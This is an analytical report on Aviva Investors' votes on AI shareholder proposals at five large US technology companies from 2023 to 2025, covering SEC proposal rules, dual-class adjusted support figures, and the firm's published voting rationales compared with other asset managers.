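# How Aviva Investors voted on AI shareholder proposals at large technology companies, 2023 to 2025

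## Aviva Investors, shareholder proposals and how the votes are counted

Aviva Investors is the asset management arm of Aviva plc, a British insurer. An asset manager invests other people's money and usually casts the votes attached to the shares it holds for them. In recent years those votes have begun to cover whether large US technology companies should report on the risks of their artificial intelligence, commission studies of its effects on human rights, or give their boards a clearer duty to oversee it. These requests are called shareholder proposals (or resolutions) because other shareholders put them on the ballot.

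*Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics, recorded how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI shareholder proposals between December 2023 and February 2025. Aviva Investors backed 12 of the 15, including ten of the 12 at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

### The firm and the shares it votes

Aviva Investors (2026) reported that it managed £262 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and operated in nine countries. That total overstates its voting power at shareholder meetings, because it includes bonds, property and other assets that carry no vote at Apple or Meta.

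Some of the money Aviva Investors manages belongs to Aviva itself. The group's Investments, Wealth and Retirement business works with the asset manager on stewardship (Aviva Investors, 2026), which means looking after holdings by talking to companies ("engagement") and by voting. Other shares are held in funds that the firm sells to savers and institutions.

Some funds with Aviva's name can vote differently from Aviva Investors. The company that runs Aviva Investors' UK funds leaves day-to-day voting to the investment manager it has appointed for each fund, according to Aviva Investors' *Voting rights strategy*, an undated summary. Often that manager is Aviva Investors Global Services, the group's main investment company. But Schroders, a separate British asset manager, runs many of the funds, including a North American equity fund and a US large-cap fund, and applies its own voting policy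 to them. (The "AI" in those funds' names stands for Aviva Investors.) Schroders opposed five of the 12 AI proposals that Aviva Investors supported, so Amazon shares held in one of those funds could be voted against a proposal that Aviva Investors favoured.

AI proposals are a tiny part of what Aviva Investors votes on. In the first half of 2025, it voted on 48,994 resolutions at 4,063 meetings, according to *The power of governance* (2025), its review of that year's season of annual general meetings (AGMs). Companies' own management proposed almost all of those resolutions, which covered matters such as electing directors, pay and appointing auditors.

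### How a proposal reaches the ballot

In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, governs shareholder proposals. A shareholder who has held at least $2,000 of a company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one may file one proposal of up to 500 words. The company must print it in the proxy statement, the document sent to all shareholders before the meeting, unless the rule allows the company to exclude it. A common ground for exclusion is that the proposal concerns the company's ordinary business. Companies that want to exclude a proposal have traditionally asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, an assurance that the staff will not recommend enforcement if the company leaves the proposal out.

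The SEC changed that process in November 2025 and gave companies more latitude, as Aviva Investors (2026) noted in its review of the 2026 AGM season. Texas had already raised its ownership requirements in May 2025. At the meetings where the firm voted, the number of shareholder resolutions fell from 904 in the first half of 2025 to 649 a year later. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reported a similar decline using figures from Broadridge, which processes shareholder votes. Support for the proposals that reached a ballot, however, rose to 27.9%. All 15 votes in the Morningstar study took place before either rule change.

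Shareholder proposals are usually not binding, even if they win a majority. State corporate law puts the board in charge of running the company, so a proposal that orders the board to act may be improper, while a recommendation is not. Proponents therefore tend to write "shareholders request", and 13 of the 15 AI proposals use that verb. The other two, on targeted advertising at Alphabet and Meta, "direct" the board to publish an assessment. The legal effect of the stronger verb was not tested, because none of the 15 proposals won a majority of all votes cast.

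An advisory vote can still put pressure on a board, which has to decide whether to ignore a large minority of its shareholders. Aviva Investors pays most attention to financially material resolutions with high support, and considers the board's response when investing.

Few asset managers could research tens of thousands of resolutions unaided, so most buy help from a proxy adviser, a firm that studies ballots and recommends how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. The service is fairly standard. The Australian Capital Territory's treasury directorate (CMTEDD), for example, receives research, voting recommendations and a database of its votes from ISS, according to CMTEDD's *Share Voting Activity 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026* (2026). The recommendations it receives follow the ISS sustainability guidelines. Advisers also publish a general "benchmark"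 policy, so one adviser may give different clients different advice on the same resolution.

### How Aviva Investors says it decides

Aviva Investors says it uses outside research for data and does not automatically follow anyone's recommendations. In the first half of 2025 it departed from its proxy adviser's benchmark on nearly 15% of resolutions, a rate it called similar to 2024's. This is good evidence that the firm does not automatically follow its adviser in general, but it is almost no evidence of how the firm votes on AI proposals. Fifteen percent of 48,994 resolutions is about 7,300, many times the number of shareholder proposals on its ballots, so most of the disagreements must have been over management's own resolutions.

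Aviva Investors' voting and environmental, social and governance (ESG) analysts draw up recommendations with fund managers and investment analysts. *Striking a balance*, the firm's review of the first eight months of 2024, contrasted attention to each company's context with "applying a binary policy". The firm later named three main criteria for shareholder resolutions: the company's context (the risk, how the company manages it and how the business is doing), the firm's experience of engaging with the company, and the firm's experience as a shareholder.

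In 2025, Aviva Investors departed from the proxy adviser's benchmark on two of three shareholder resolutions about pay. The campaign group ShareAction and its allies filed the three resolutions at the British retailers Marks & Spencer, JD Sports and Next, asking each company to disclose more about how it sets employees' pay. The benchmark was to vote for all three. Aviva Investors voted against the resolution at Marks & Spencer, which already paid its direct employees the Real Living Wage (a voluntary standard). It voted for the one at JD Sports, which did not pay the Real Living Wage and disclosed little about wages. At Next, which did not pay it either, the firm abstained because it had found the company receptive in private talks.

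So a vote against a proposal does not necessarily mean that Aviva Investors thinks the issue is unimportant. It may think that the company is already doing well enough, or that talking to the company will achieve more. This method is hard for an outsider to test. Because the firm considers company context, past engagement and shareholder experience, it could justify nearly any single vote, and an outsider can see a pattern only across a series of votes.

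Aviva Investors has committed itself further on human rights, writing that it typically supports shareholder proposals for improvements in human rights, human rights due diligence and disclosures. Due diligence here means finding out what harm a company may be doing to people and dealing with it. The firm expects companies to have a robust process for this, and in 2024 it voted against the chair of the US retailer Costco over the company's human rights policies and practices. Several AI proposals concern human rights directly, including those for a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a company's activities affect, or could affect, people's human rights. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, but this is the closest the firm came to saying in advance how it would vote on these proposals.

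The firm has published little guidance on AI itself. In its March 2025 preview of the AGM season, Aviva Investors (2025) forecast that shareholders would file fewer proposals on partisan subjects and more on newer subjects, such as AI and biodiversity, whose risks are still poorly understood. It did not say how it would vote on AI resolutions, but it promised to judge proposals by long-term value creation and to prioritise governance, transparency and accountability. Its August 2025 review of the season did not mention AI. A year later, Aviva Investors reported more resolutions on the governance of AI, which it "widely supported".

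Any formal rule on AI would belong in the Global Voting Policy, a 22-page document listed on Aviva Investors' *Policies* page. It is unconfirmed whether any edition from 2023 to 2026 contains such a rule. The firm's articles on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 seasons refer to its voting policy on other subjects, such as bonus deferrals and virtual meetings, but quote nothing from it on AI.

### Raw support and adjusted support

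Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, in which an ordinary voting share carries one vote and a founder's share carries ten. This gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, though he owns a much smaller part of the company. A published result of 17% in favour therefore combines insiders' votes with everyone else's.

Morningstar calculates adjusted support, the share of independent shareholders' votes in favour of a proposal. This excludes votes by founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. Stewart and Meng call a resolution significant if its adjusted support is at least 30%, and seven of the 15 AI proposals reached that level.

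Meta's 2024 vote on a proposal for a report about misinformation from generative AI shows how large the correction can be. It received 17% of all votes and 54% of independent votes. Suppose that no insider voted in favour. Then every supporting vote came from an independent holder, and

*support among all votes = support among independent votes × independent holders' share of all votes*

0.17 = 0.54 × share

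which makes the share 0.17 / 0.54, or about 31%. Insiders cast the remaining 69%. Had every independent shareholder at Meta voted yes, the proposal would still have failed, with 31% of the total.

Independent holders' support for the proposal was at most 31%, give or take a point or two for rounding in the published percentages. That figure assumes no insiders voted in favour. If 5% of insider votes supported the proposal, independent support would drop to about 24%.

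The same division works for the other AI proposals at the two companies in 2024:

| Proposal | All votes in favour | Independent votes in favour | Implied independent share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, misinformation report | 17% | 54% | 31% |
| Meta, assessment of targeted advertising | 14% | 46% | 30% |
| Alphabet, misinformation report | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Alphabet, assessment of targeted advertising | 19% | 48% | 40% |
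| Alphabet, board oversight of AI | 7% | 19% | 37% |

The mix of voters at a single meeting should barely change between items, and the implied shares within each company do agree, allowing for rounding. This is consistent with the assumption that insiders gave no support, but does not independently prove it, because Morningstar may have made the same assumption when it removed their votes.

Apple and Microsoft have no such founder shares, so their raw and adjusted figures are identical for every AI proposal. At Amazon the two figures differ by one point, 10% against 11%. The adjustment therefore matters a great deal for Alphabet and Meta but hardly at all for the other three, and ranking the five companies' results by raw support gives the wrong order. Of the 15 proposals, Meta's on misinformation had the most support among independent holders, but its raw support was lower than the 21%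 for one at Microsoft.

### Where the vote record comes from

Aviva Investors publishes its voting records on its website, but the yearly vote files on its *Policies* page cover only 2009 to 2017, well before the first AI proposal in the Morningstar study. An index of the firm's documents lists its annual reviews for 2015 to 2023. In the summary of its 2025 sustainability review, Aviva Investors describes voting as one part of its stewardship but mentions no individual AI vote. More recent votes must be public in some form, because Morningstar found the firm's decisions on all 15 proposals.

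Stewart and Meng assembled their data from Morningstar's proxy voting database, public filings and managers' voluntary disclosures, as they stood on 7 May 2025. They covered 20 US and 15 European managers. A manager's funds can vote differently from one another, so they counted the majority's decision as the manager's vote. They marked a vote as split if at least 40% of the funds voted differently from the majority, or if the disclosures did not show the exact division.

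None of Aviva's 15 votes carries that mark, but the mark would not show a smaller group of funds that voted differently. The funds that Schroders runs are an obvious place to look for one. The study lists the votes of the US manager Fidelity separately from those of Geode, the outside firm that runs Fidelity's index funds, but it makes no such separation for Aviva.

The study's dates are a bigger limitation. Thirteen of the 15 votes took place in 2024, and the other two were at Microsoft in December 2023 and Apple in February 2025. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta hold their annual meetings in May or June, so the study misses their 2023 meetings, and it appeared too early to cover their 2025 meetings or Microsoft's in December 2025. It also leaves out a 2024 proposal on AI at Paramount Global, because so few of that company's voting shares trade freely.

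A voting rationale is the short explanation an asset manager publishes for a vote. Stewart and Meng print only a selection of these. They include Aviva's rationale for eight of the 15 proposals, but none for Amazon or for either vote at Meta.

One of the eight rationales looks like a mistake. Under the Alphabet proposal for a human rights assessment of targeted advertising, the study quotes Aviva on the audit committee's duty to oversee AI. That was the subject of a different Alphabet proposal, under which the study quotes Aviva in almost identical words. The same page quotes Fidelity International, Legal & General, Norges Bank Investment Management and Schroders as opponents of the assessment, but the study's voting table shows all four in favour. Some of the reasons were most likely put under the wrong Alphabet proposal during editing. The table records that Aviva voted for the assessment,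 but its reason is unknown, which leaves seven usable rationales for 15 votes.

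## Alphabet, Meta and Amazon: board oversight, misinformation and human rights

### The 2020 proposal for a human rights committee

Aviva Investors was pressing Alphabet, Google's parent company, over the effects of its technology four years before most of the votes in the Morningstar study. *Shareholders call on Alphabet to strengthen its human rights policies* (McIntyre, 2020) lists Aviva Investors among at least ten shareholders who had filed a proposal for an independent committee to monitor human rights risks in Alphabet's business and products. Eighty-three investors had written to Alphabet in late 2019 asking it to do more on human rights, and the company had refused to meet them.

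Alphabet's shareholders voted on such a committee in June 2020, with 16% of votes in favour, according to NEI Investments' *Alphabet Investors Celebrate Results of Shareholder Resolution* (2020). The company, meeting and request all match McIntyre's description, so this is almost certainly the same proposal. NEI, a Canadian asset manager, was one of four lead filers. Aviva Investors was presumably among the 15 other co-filers, whom NEI did not name. The filers were concerned about privacy and algorithms that could worsen bias, reinforce discrimination or help spread disinformation. Shareholders raised much the same concerns in proposals about AI in 2024.

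NEI put support among independent shareholders at roughly 45%. It said executives and directors controlled about 53% of the voting shares, which leaves 47% for independent shareholders and would put their support at 34% (0.16 / 0.47). The higher figure makes sense if some independent shareholders did not vote. With 18% of all possible votes uncast, the insiders' 53% becomes 64.6% of the votes cast, which leaves 35.4% for independent shareholders and puts their support at 45% (0.16 / 0.354).

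Alphabet added human rights to its board's formal duties in 2020, according to the investors behind a later proposal. The text of that later proposal appears in *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network with a database of shareholder proposals. The filers of the earlier proposal had wanted a separate committee, but Alphabet gave the duty to its existing audit committee. It is unclear whether the vote on the earlier proposal led to the change.

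### Board oversight of AI

By 2024 the charter of Alphabet's audit committee gave it duties covering privacy, security and human rights but did not expressly mention AI. Trillium Asset Management filed a proposal to add AI, according to Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2024 Big Tech Proposals* (2024). The proposal, item 11 at the meeting of 7 June 2024, would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles. The seven principles, which Google published in 2018, include avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and building in privacy.

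The supporting statement, which PRI reproduces, cited 2023 press reports that Google was growing less cautious. One was about generative AI tools that would give people life advice. Another described Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, behaving erratically after Google connected it to users' email and documents. The filer could not tell how the board settled conflicts between the principles and the company's financial goals.

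The proposal won 7.4% of all votes and 19% of independent votes. Aviva Investors voted for it. Stewart and Meng quote the firm's explanation that the proposal "codifies the audit Committee's oversight responsibility for issues related to AI" rather than seeking a new oversight structure. The firm added that this would give shareholders clarity and make specific directors accountable.

That reason fits the first half of the request better than the second. Writing down that a committee oversees AI may only record what the committee already does, but requiring it to ensure "comprehensive and complete implementation" of a set of principles is a heavier duty, which Aviva Investors did not discuss. Legal & General and Schroders also thought that Alphabet's board already had adequate oversight of AI, but voted against the proposal for that reason. Aviva Investors differed from them in the value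 it put on having the responsibility in writing.

At Amazon's meeting on 22 May 2024, 16 days before Alphabet's, Aviva Investors voted for a proposal that did seek a new structure, a board committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI (item 16). The committee could have met employees, customers and suppliers and hired its own experts. According to PRI, the proponents argued that companies had developed and deployed AI without adequate human rights due diligence. The proposal won 10% of all votes and 11% of independent ones. It failed along with the other 13 outside proposals on the ballot (Bensinger, *Amazon.com investors reject all 14 outside proposals at meeting*).

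So Aviva Investors cannot have supported only proposals that required no new structure. The 2020 proposal also suggests this, because in it the firm itself asked Alphabet for a new committee. The simplest reading is that the firm favoured the 2024 Alphabet request partly because it was modest, but was willing to back more demanding requests too. The Amazon proposal was also about human rights, and Aviva Investors says it typically supports shareholders' requests for improvement in that area. It may also have thought Amazon's existing oversight was weaker than Alphabet's. Without a published reason for the Amazon vote, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

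British pension schemes also publish yearly implementation statements that describe some of their managers' most significant votes. Asahi Glass Fluoropolymers Pension Scheme's *Annual Implementation Statement for the Year Ended 30 November 2024* (2025) covers an Aviva fund that tracks US shares and had 3.7% of its money in Amazon. The vote it describes for that fund was at the same Amazon meeting but concerned plastic packaging. Aviva supported that proposal because it matched a May 2023 investor statement on plastics. Aviva Investors also used the plastics vote as its Amazon example in its review of the 2024 season.

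The trustees selected one vote per fund from their own list of priorities, which favoured subjects such as climate and pay, so their choice of example is weak evidence of how much the AI vote mattered to Aviva. The statement is more useful for understanding how Aviva reaches its decisions. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis sends Aviva standard benchmark reports and custom research based on Aviva's own policy, and Aviva can override the custom research. Some of Aviva's published reasons may therefore have begun as an adviser's draft, which would help explain why a reason given at one company fits badly with a vote at another, but this is a guess.

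### Misinformation from generative AI

Shareholders voted on nearly identical proposals about generative AI, which produces text, images or video, at Meta on 29 May 2024 and at Alphabet on 7 June. Under each proposal, the board would publish a report within a year and update it annually. The report would assess the risks that AI-driven misinformation posed to the company's operations and finances and to public welfare, explain how the company planned to address the harm, and say how it would measure success. Alphabet's version (item 12) expressly covered misinformation that AI amplifies, as well as misinformation it generates or spreads.

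Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led the Meta proposal (item 6), and the non-profit Open MIC co-filed it, according to Open MIC's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*. As part of their legal argument, the filers referred in the supporting statement on PRI's page to the long-standing US law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. That protection may not extend to material that Meta's own AI produces. The filers thought Meta was releasing such products faster than it was assessing their dangers.

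Aviva Investors voted for both proposals. They were among the most popular of the 15 with independent shareholders, receiving 54% of independent votes at Meta and 46% at Alphabet. Aviva Investors published a reason only for its Alphabet vote. It wrote that Alphabet might face significant risks from generative AI given the nature and scope of its operations, and that a report would give shareholders more insight into the potential financial risks.

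This explanation would suit almost any large technology company, and it leaves out the proposal's concern with public welfare. The main objection was that Alphabet already disclosed enough or was improving its disclosures, which is why BlackRock, the US asset manager, voted against the proposal. Aviva Investors did not identify anything missing from those disclosures. Aberdeen, another British manager, was more specific about why it supported the Meta proposal. After talks with the company, it doubted that Meta could cope with the volume of AI-generated content from third parties.

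The Alphabet reason would fit Meta just as well, and the near-identical requests make a similar line of thought likely.

### Human rights and targeted advertising

At the same two meetings, shareholders voted on whether each company should commission an independent human rights impact assessment of its AI-driven targeted advertising, which uses data about people to decide which advertisements they see. The Alphabet proposal (item 13) won 18.56% of all votes, according to PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Supporters of the proposal argued that the algorithms can worsen discrimination and that tracking users across websites puts their privacy at risk.

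The filers also had a precedent from Google, which in 2019 published a summary of an outside human rights assessment of its facial recognition algorithm for celebrities. Advertising brought in about 80% of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, and the filers thought an advertising system that affects billions of people deserved the same scrutiny. A similar proposal at Meta (item 10), about Facebook, won 14% of all votes. Independent support was 48% at Alphabet and 46% at Meta.

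Aviva Investors backed both. But the reason that the Morningstar study prints for its Alphabet vote appears to belong to the audit committee proposal.

Other entries on that page support this explanation. Aberdeen defends a "requested amendment" to a committee charter, and all four managers wrongly listed as opponents of the assessment had opposed the audit committee proposal. Only some of the page is wrong, however, since it also quotes Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal on the value of a human rights assessment.

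Aviva Investors' original reason was not found, and the printed text is not a reliable source for its view on advertising. Its general policy of supporting human rights due diligence is a better guide. The two votes on advertising are the easiest to explain of the six at these three companies in 2024.

### The 2023 and 2025 meetings

Investors filed an earlier version of the advertising proposal for Alphabet's 2023 meeting. It asked for an assessment of Google's targeted advertising "throughout its business operations", according to Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2023), but did not mention AI. The filers added AI to the wording a year later. Alphabet's shareholders also voted in 2023 on a proposal for a performance review of the audit committee. It won about 8%, with 1.07 billion votes in favour and 11.72 billion against, according to Alphabet's *2023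 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

We did not find how Aviva Investors voted on either proposal. PRI lets investors announce their votes in advance, and Aviva Investors is not among the seven listed in PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Targeted Ad Policies and Practices*. It supported the 2024 version of that proposal without appearing on PRI's list, so its absence here does not indicate that it opposed the proposal.

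The Morningstar count also leaves out some AI proposals. Investor Alliance for Human Rights listed two that shareholders were refiling at Amazon for 2024, one about facial recognition and Amazon's Rekognition software and the other about how Amazon checks its customers. Aviva Investors' votes on these were not found either, so its 12 votes out of 15 are not a full tally of its votes on AI proposals at these companies.

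In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted again on a proposal for the advertising assessment. The pension plan of the United Church of Canada was the lead filer in a coalition run by the Canadian shareholder group SHARE, according to SHARE's *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025). The filers "requested" the assessment, whereas in 2024 they had "directed" the board to publish one. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices* sets out their new complaint that Alphabet had announced more than 30 advertising features and products in a single quarter, and shareholders could not see what human rights checks it had made. Support fell to 14.3%.

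A second proposal at Alphabet asked for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop, train and deploy AI. According to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filers cited a class action over Google's tracking of people who used private browsing. Meta's shareholders voted on the same request. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* lists a €1.2 billion European privacy fine among the filers' examples. Amazon also received the request, according to another PRI page.

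The third AI proposal at Alphabet came from the opposite political direction. Its filers feared that rules against misinformation and hate speech were leading generative AI to censor religious and political views, and they wanted a report on how the board oversaw that risk. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* gives the proposal's text. The proposal received 57 million votes for and 12.41 billion against, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*.

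Meta's shareholders also voted on a proposal for a report about software that detects deepfakes (realistic fake images or video) in child exploitation, the subject of PRI's *Report on risks of deepfakes in online child exploitation*. At Amazon, shareholders had called for a new committee in 2024. The next year they made a milder request, urging the board to commission an outside assessment of how well its existing committees oversaw AI's human rights risks. PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* records 10.27% support for this proposal, almost the same as for the 2024 one.

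Because insiders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, the last column below gives a rough estimate of independent support. It assumes that independent holders cast the same share of votes as in 2024 (about 39% at Alphabet, just over 30% at Meta and 91% at Amazon) and that no insider voted in favour.

| 2025 proposal | All votes in favour | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, assessment of targeted advertising | 14.3% | 37% |
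| Alphabet, AI data use | 12.4% | 32% |
| Alphabet, religious or political bias in AI | 0.5% | 1% |
| Meta, AI data use | 9.9% | 33% |
| Meta, deepfake detection | 6.5% | 21% |
| Amazon, assessment of board oversight of AI | 10.3% | 11% |
| Amazon, AI data use | not found | not found |

We could not find Aviva Investors' votes on these seven proposals. It probably supported the advertising assessment again, since the request had barely changed. Its votes on the data proposals are harder to infer, because in the previous six months it had opposed a very similar request at Microsoft and supported one at Apple. Its wider record is little help, since it backed 46% of social shareholder resolutions in the first half of 2025. It was least likely to have supported the bias proposal, given how few shareholders did.

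### Alphabet's new committee charters

In October 2025 Alphabet set up a separate Risk & Compliance Committee to focus on regulatory and operational risks, which the audit committee had traditionally overseen. Investors had been trying to extend the board's oversight since 2020. Alphabet (2026) described the change to shareholders as a stronger framework for managing risk.

Investors who filed a proposal for the 2026 meeting saw the October changes as a step backwards. They said, in an account that PRI reproduces, that the changes removed oversight of civil and human rights from the committees' charters. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can create a specialist committee and drop a named duty at the same time. If the filers are right, Alphabet reversed the change it made in the year of the proposal that Aviva Investors co-filed.

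The filers asked Alphabet to give the audit committee formal oversight of responsible AI, including AI risks to the human rights of users and others. They argued that the charter left it unclear whether the board formally oversaw such risks, while Alphabet was investing more than $75 billion in 2025. They named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had already given a board committee a similar duty.

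The proposal won just under 4% of the votes, about half the 2024 version's share. Support for proposals on AI misinformation also fell, from 18% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2026, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, though the 2026 proposal asked for an outside assessment of further action.

Aviva Investors said after the 2026 season that it had widely supported resolutions on the governance of AI, but its vote on the 2026 Alphabet proposal was not found. The reason it gave in 2024 for backing the earlier proposal would be harder to apply to this one. The earlier proposal would have written down a responsibility that the audit committee already had, whereas the 2026 filers wanted human rights oversight that, they said, Alphabet had just removed.

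## Microsoft and Apple: misinformation, training data and oil and gas

Between December 2023 and February 2025, Aviva Investors voted on six AI proposals at Microsoft and Apple. It supported four and opposed two, which were among the three AI proposals it opposed overall. Five of the seven usable reasons for its votes also concern these two companies.

### Misinformation at Microsoft, December 2023

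Arjuna Capital, which later led the misinformation proposal at Meta, brought a very similar one to Microsoft's meeting on 7 December 2023. In both, Arjuna asked how well the company's efforts against misinformation worked.

Much of the argument in Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Misinformation Proposal* (2023) was legal. Arjuna argued that falsehoods from an AI system could lead to defamation suits, and noted that European and Canadian data protection authorities were already investigating ChatGPT, the chatbot from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Arjuna also pointed out that Microsoft had eliminated its AI ethics and society team that March.

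The proposal won 21% of the vote, with Aviva Investors in favour. The firm's full published reason, which Stewart and Meng reproduce, was that AI "could present significant risks to the Company and therefore further disclosure is warranted". The firm mentioned neither misinformation nor anything Microsoft already published, and its reason was even more general than the one it later gave at Alphabet.

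Aberdeen accepted that the concern was valid but voted against the proposal because Microsoft had signed the European Code of Practice on Disinformation, had promised the US government a yearly report on how it governs AI, and already published several reports on AI risks. Candriam, another European manager, acknowledged that Microsoft published documents on its AI policies but voted for the proposal because it wanted more on misinformation specifically. Aviva Investors may have thought the same, but it did not indicate this in its one-sentence explanation.

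### Apple's use of AI, February 2024

At Apple's meeting on 28 February 2024, the US union federation AFL-CIO proposed a report on how the company used AI in its business, including any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple told its shareholders to vote no. The filers were worried about privacy, faked media in elections and the effect on jobs, according to City AM's *Apple faces major UK investor rebellion over lack of AI transparency*. Hudson (2024) reported in *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks* that the AFL-CIO had withdrawn similar proposals at Walt Disney and Comcast after both agreed to disclose more.

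The Apple proposal received 37.53% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*. This was the highest support for any of the six proposals. Aviva Investors voted for it, but the Morningstar study does not give the firm's reason, and none was found elsewhere.

Other managers' reasons are a fair guide, since all 15 European managers in the study supported the proposal. Several complained about how little Apple had published. Allianz Global Investors thought that shareholders could not evaluate Apple's AI risks without more disclosure. Candriam found that Apple's guidelines broadly covered the social issues in the proposal but did not specifically address the harm AI could do. Aberdeen talked to Apple and the filers and decided that the request would let Apple keep proprietary information out of the report.

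### Oil and gas, December 2024

Microsoft's shareholders voted on six outside proposals on 10 December 2024, three of them about AI. The board opposed all six, citing existing programmes and safeguards, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. Aviva Investors voted against two of the three AI proposals.

One proposal was for a report on the risks to Microsoft of supplying AI and other advanced technology for new oil and gas production. Its supporters argued in a memo, *Report on the Risks of Advanced Technology for Oil and Gas Extraction* (2024), that Microsoft's custom tools for fossil fuel extraction exposed it to material financial risks. The proposal won 10% of the vote.

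Aviva Investors cited a "lack of compelling rationale". That could mean it thought the risk was small, that Microsoft already managed it, or that a report would be no use to investors. Aberdeen also voted against, but gave reasons that an outsider can check. Microsoft required energy companies to have a target for their operational emissions before it would do customised business with them. Emissions in Microsoft's wider value chain had risen by 30.9%, but Aberdeen attributed most of the increase to building data centres.

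Morningstar counted the oil and gas proposal because AI was among the tools it covered, but the argument was about climate risk, so the vote is weak evidence of Aviva Investors' position on AI oversight.

### Misinformation again, December 2024

The misinformation proposal returned with the same wording as the year before and won 19% of the vote. Aviva Investors supported it again, this time with an explanation of just over 100 words. The firm thought misinformation was a growing risk as Microsoft invested in AI and built it into more products. Stewart and Meng quote the firm as seeing gaps in Microsoft's reporting, "particularly regarding the effectiveness of its mitigation efforts". Aviva Investors wanted a detailed account of how Microsoft was reducing the risk to its operations and finances.

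Aviva Investors had moved from a general belief that AI was risky to a specific complaint that Microsoft had not shown its measures to be working. Microsoft had meanwhile disclosed more, publishing a Responsible AI Transparency Report in 2024. If Aviva Investors' analysts had read it, one would expect a narrower complaint. But the firm did not mention the report, and the filers had asked about effectiveness in both years, so someone who had read only the ballot could also have written the new reason.

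Aberdeen did discuss the report, and voted against the proposal because of it. Microsoft had explained how it identified, measured and managed AI risks, and had included an outside assessment of its work against misinformation in Designer, one of its AI products. Aberdeen concluded that Microsoft was reporting thoroughly.

The two managers may have disagreed more about how much evidence is enough than about the facts. An outside assessment of one product is some evidence that Microsoft's measures work, but Microsoft was adding generative AI to many other products.

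### Two nearly identical proposals on training data

An AI model learns from training data, which can include books, news articles, web pages and people's personal information. The third AI proposal at Microsoft's 2024 meeting was about where that data comes from. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative US campaign group, filed the proposal and urged shareholders to support it in *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024).

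Eleven weeks later, Apple's shareholders voted on another NLPC proposal. In its supporting statement, *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage* (2025), NLPC suggested that the open internet might not hold enough data for AI developers, who might then take personal information, copyrighted works or confidential business information without permission.

| | Microsoft, 10 December 2024 | Apple, 25 February 2025 |
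|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | To operations, finances and public welfare | To operations, finances and public health, safety and welfare |
| Conduct | "Real or potential" unethical or improper use of external data | Apple's unethical or improper use of external data |
| AI activities | Developing and training AI products | Developing and training AI projects, and implementation |
| Safeguards | Steps to reduce the risks, and how Microsoft measures their effectiveness | Steps to reduce the risks, and how Apple measures their effectiveness |
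| Timing | Within a year, then annually | Within a year, then annually |
| Support | 36.2% | 11.6% |
| Aviva Investors' vote | Against | For |

The proposals differ mainly in how they describe the conduct. The Microsoft proposal allowed for the possibility that no misuse had happened, while the Apple proposal was worded as if it had. A manager that cared about this distinction would have found the Microsoft proposal easier to support. The filer's politics cannot explain Aviva Investors' choice either, since NLPC filed both.

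Aviva Investors opposed the Microsoft proposal because the company had "demonstrated sufficient practices to address the intent of the resolution". At Apple, it cited a lawsuit alleging that Siri, the company's voice assistant, eavesdropped on users, and Apple's partnership with OpenAI, which faced several copyright cases. It wrote that more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Apple was reducing the risks of its data sourcing.

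Of the 35 managers that Stewart and Meng studied, only Aviva Investors voted against the Microsoft proposal and for the Apple one. Fidelity International, Invesco and Principal did the reverse. So did NILGOSC, the pension fund for local government workers in Northern Ireland, which favoured more transparency at Microsoft but considered Apple's disclosure adequate. NILGOSC also objected that the Apple request could be seen as favouring a political agenda. That objection should have applied equally to NLPC's proposal at Microsoft.

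Aviva Investors also departed from an adviser's recommendation at Microsoft. Glass Lewis, whose research it receives, recommended voting for the misinformation and data proposals and against the oil and gas proposal. Aviva Investors voted the same way on misinformation and on oil and gas, but voted against the data proposal. The data vote is therefore less likely to have been a default, though the custom research Glass Lewis prepares for the firm may have recommended something different.

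### What Microsoft and Apple had disclosed

Microsoft had published more about its AI practices in general, including the Responsible AI Transparency Report and other public writing about its responsible AI programme. But on training data, Aberdeen found little beyond a pledge to prevent copyright infringement, with no detailed strategy behind it. It therefore supported the data proposal on the same day that it opposed the one on misinformation. Since Microsoft was already reporting on AI, Aberdeen did not think the extra work would be a great burden.

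Aviva Investors came to the opposite conclusion on both subjects: it thought Microsoft's account of misinformation had gaps and its data practices were sufficient. Aberdeen's position is easier to test because it named the documents it read and what was missing from them. Allianz Global Investors and Candriam also found Microsoft's AI risk disclosure too general on training data, and they thought the copyright risk was rising.

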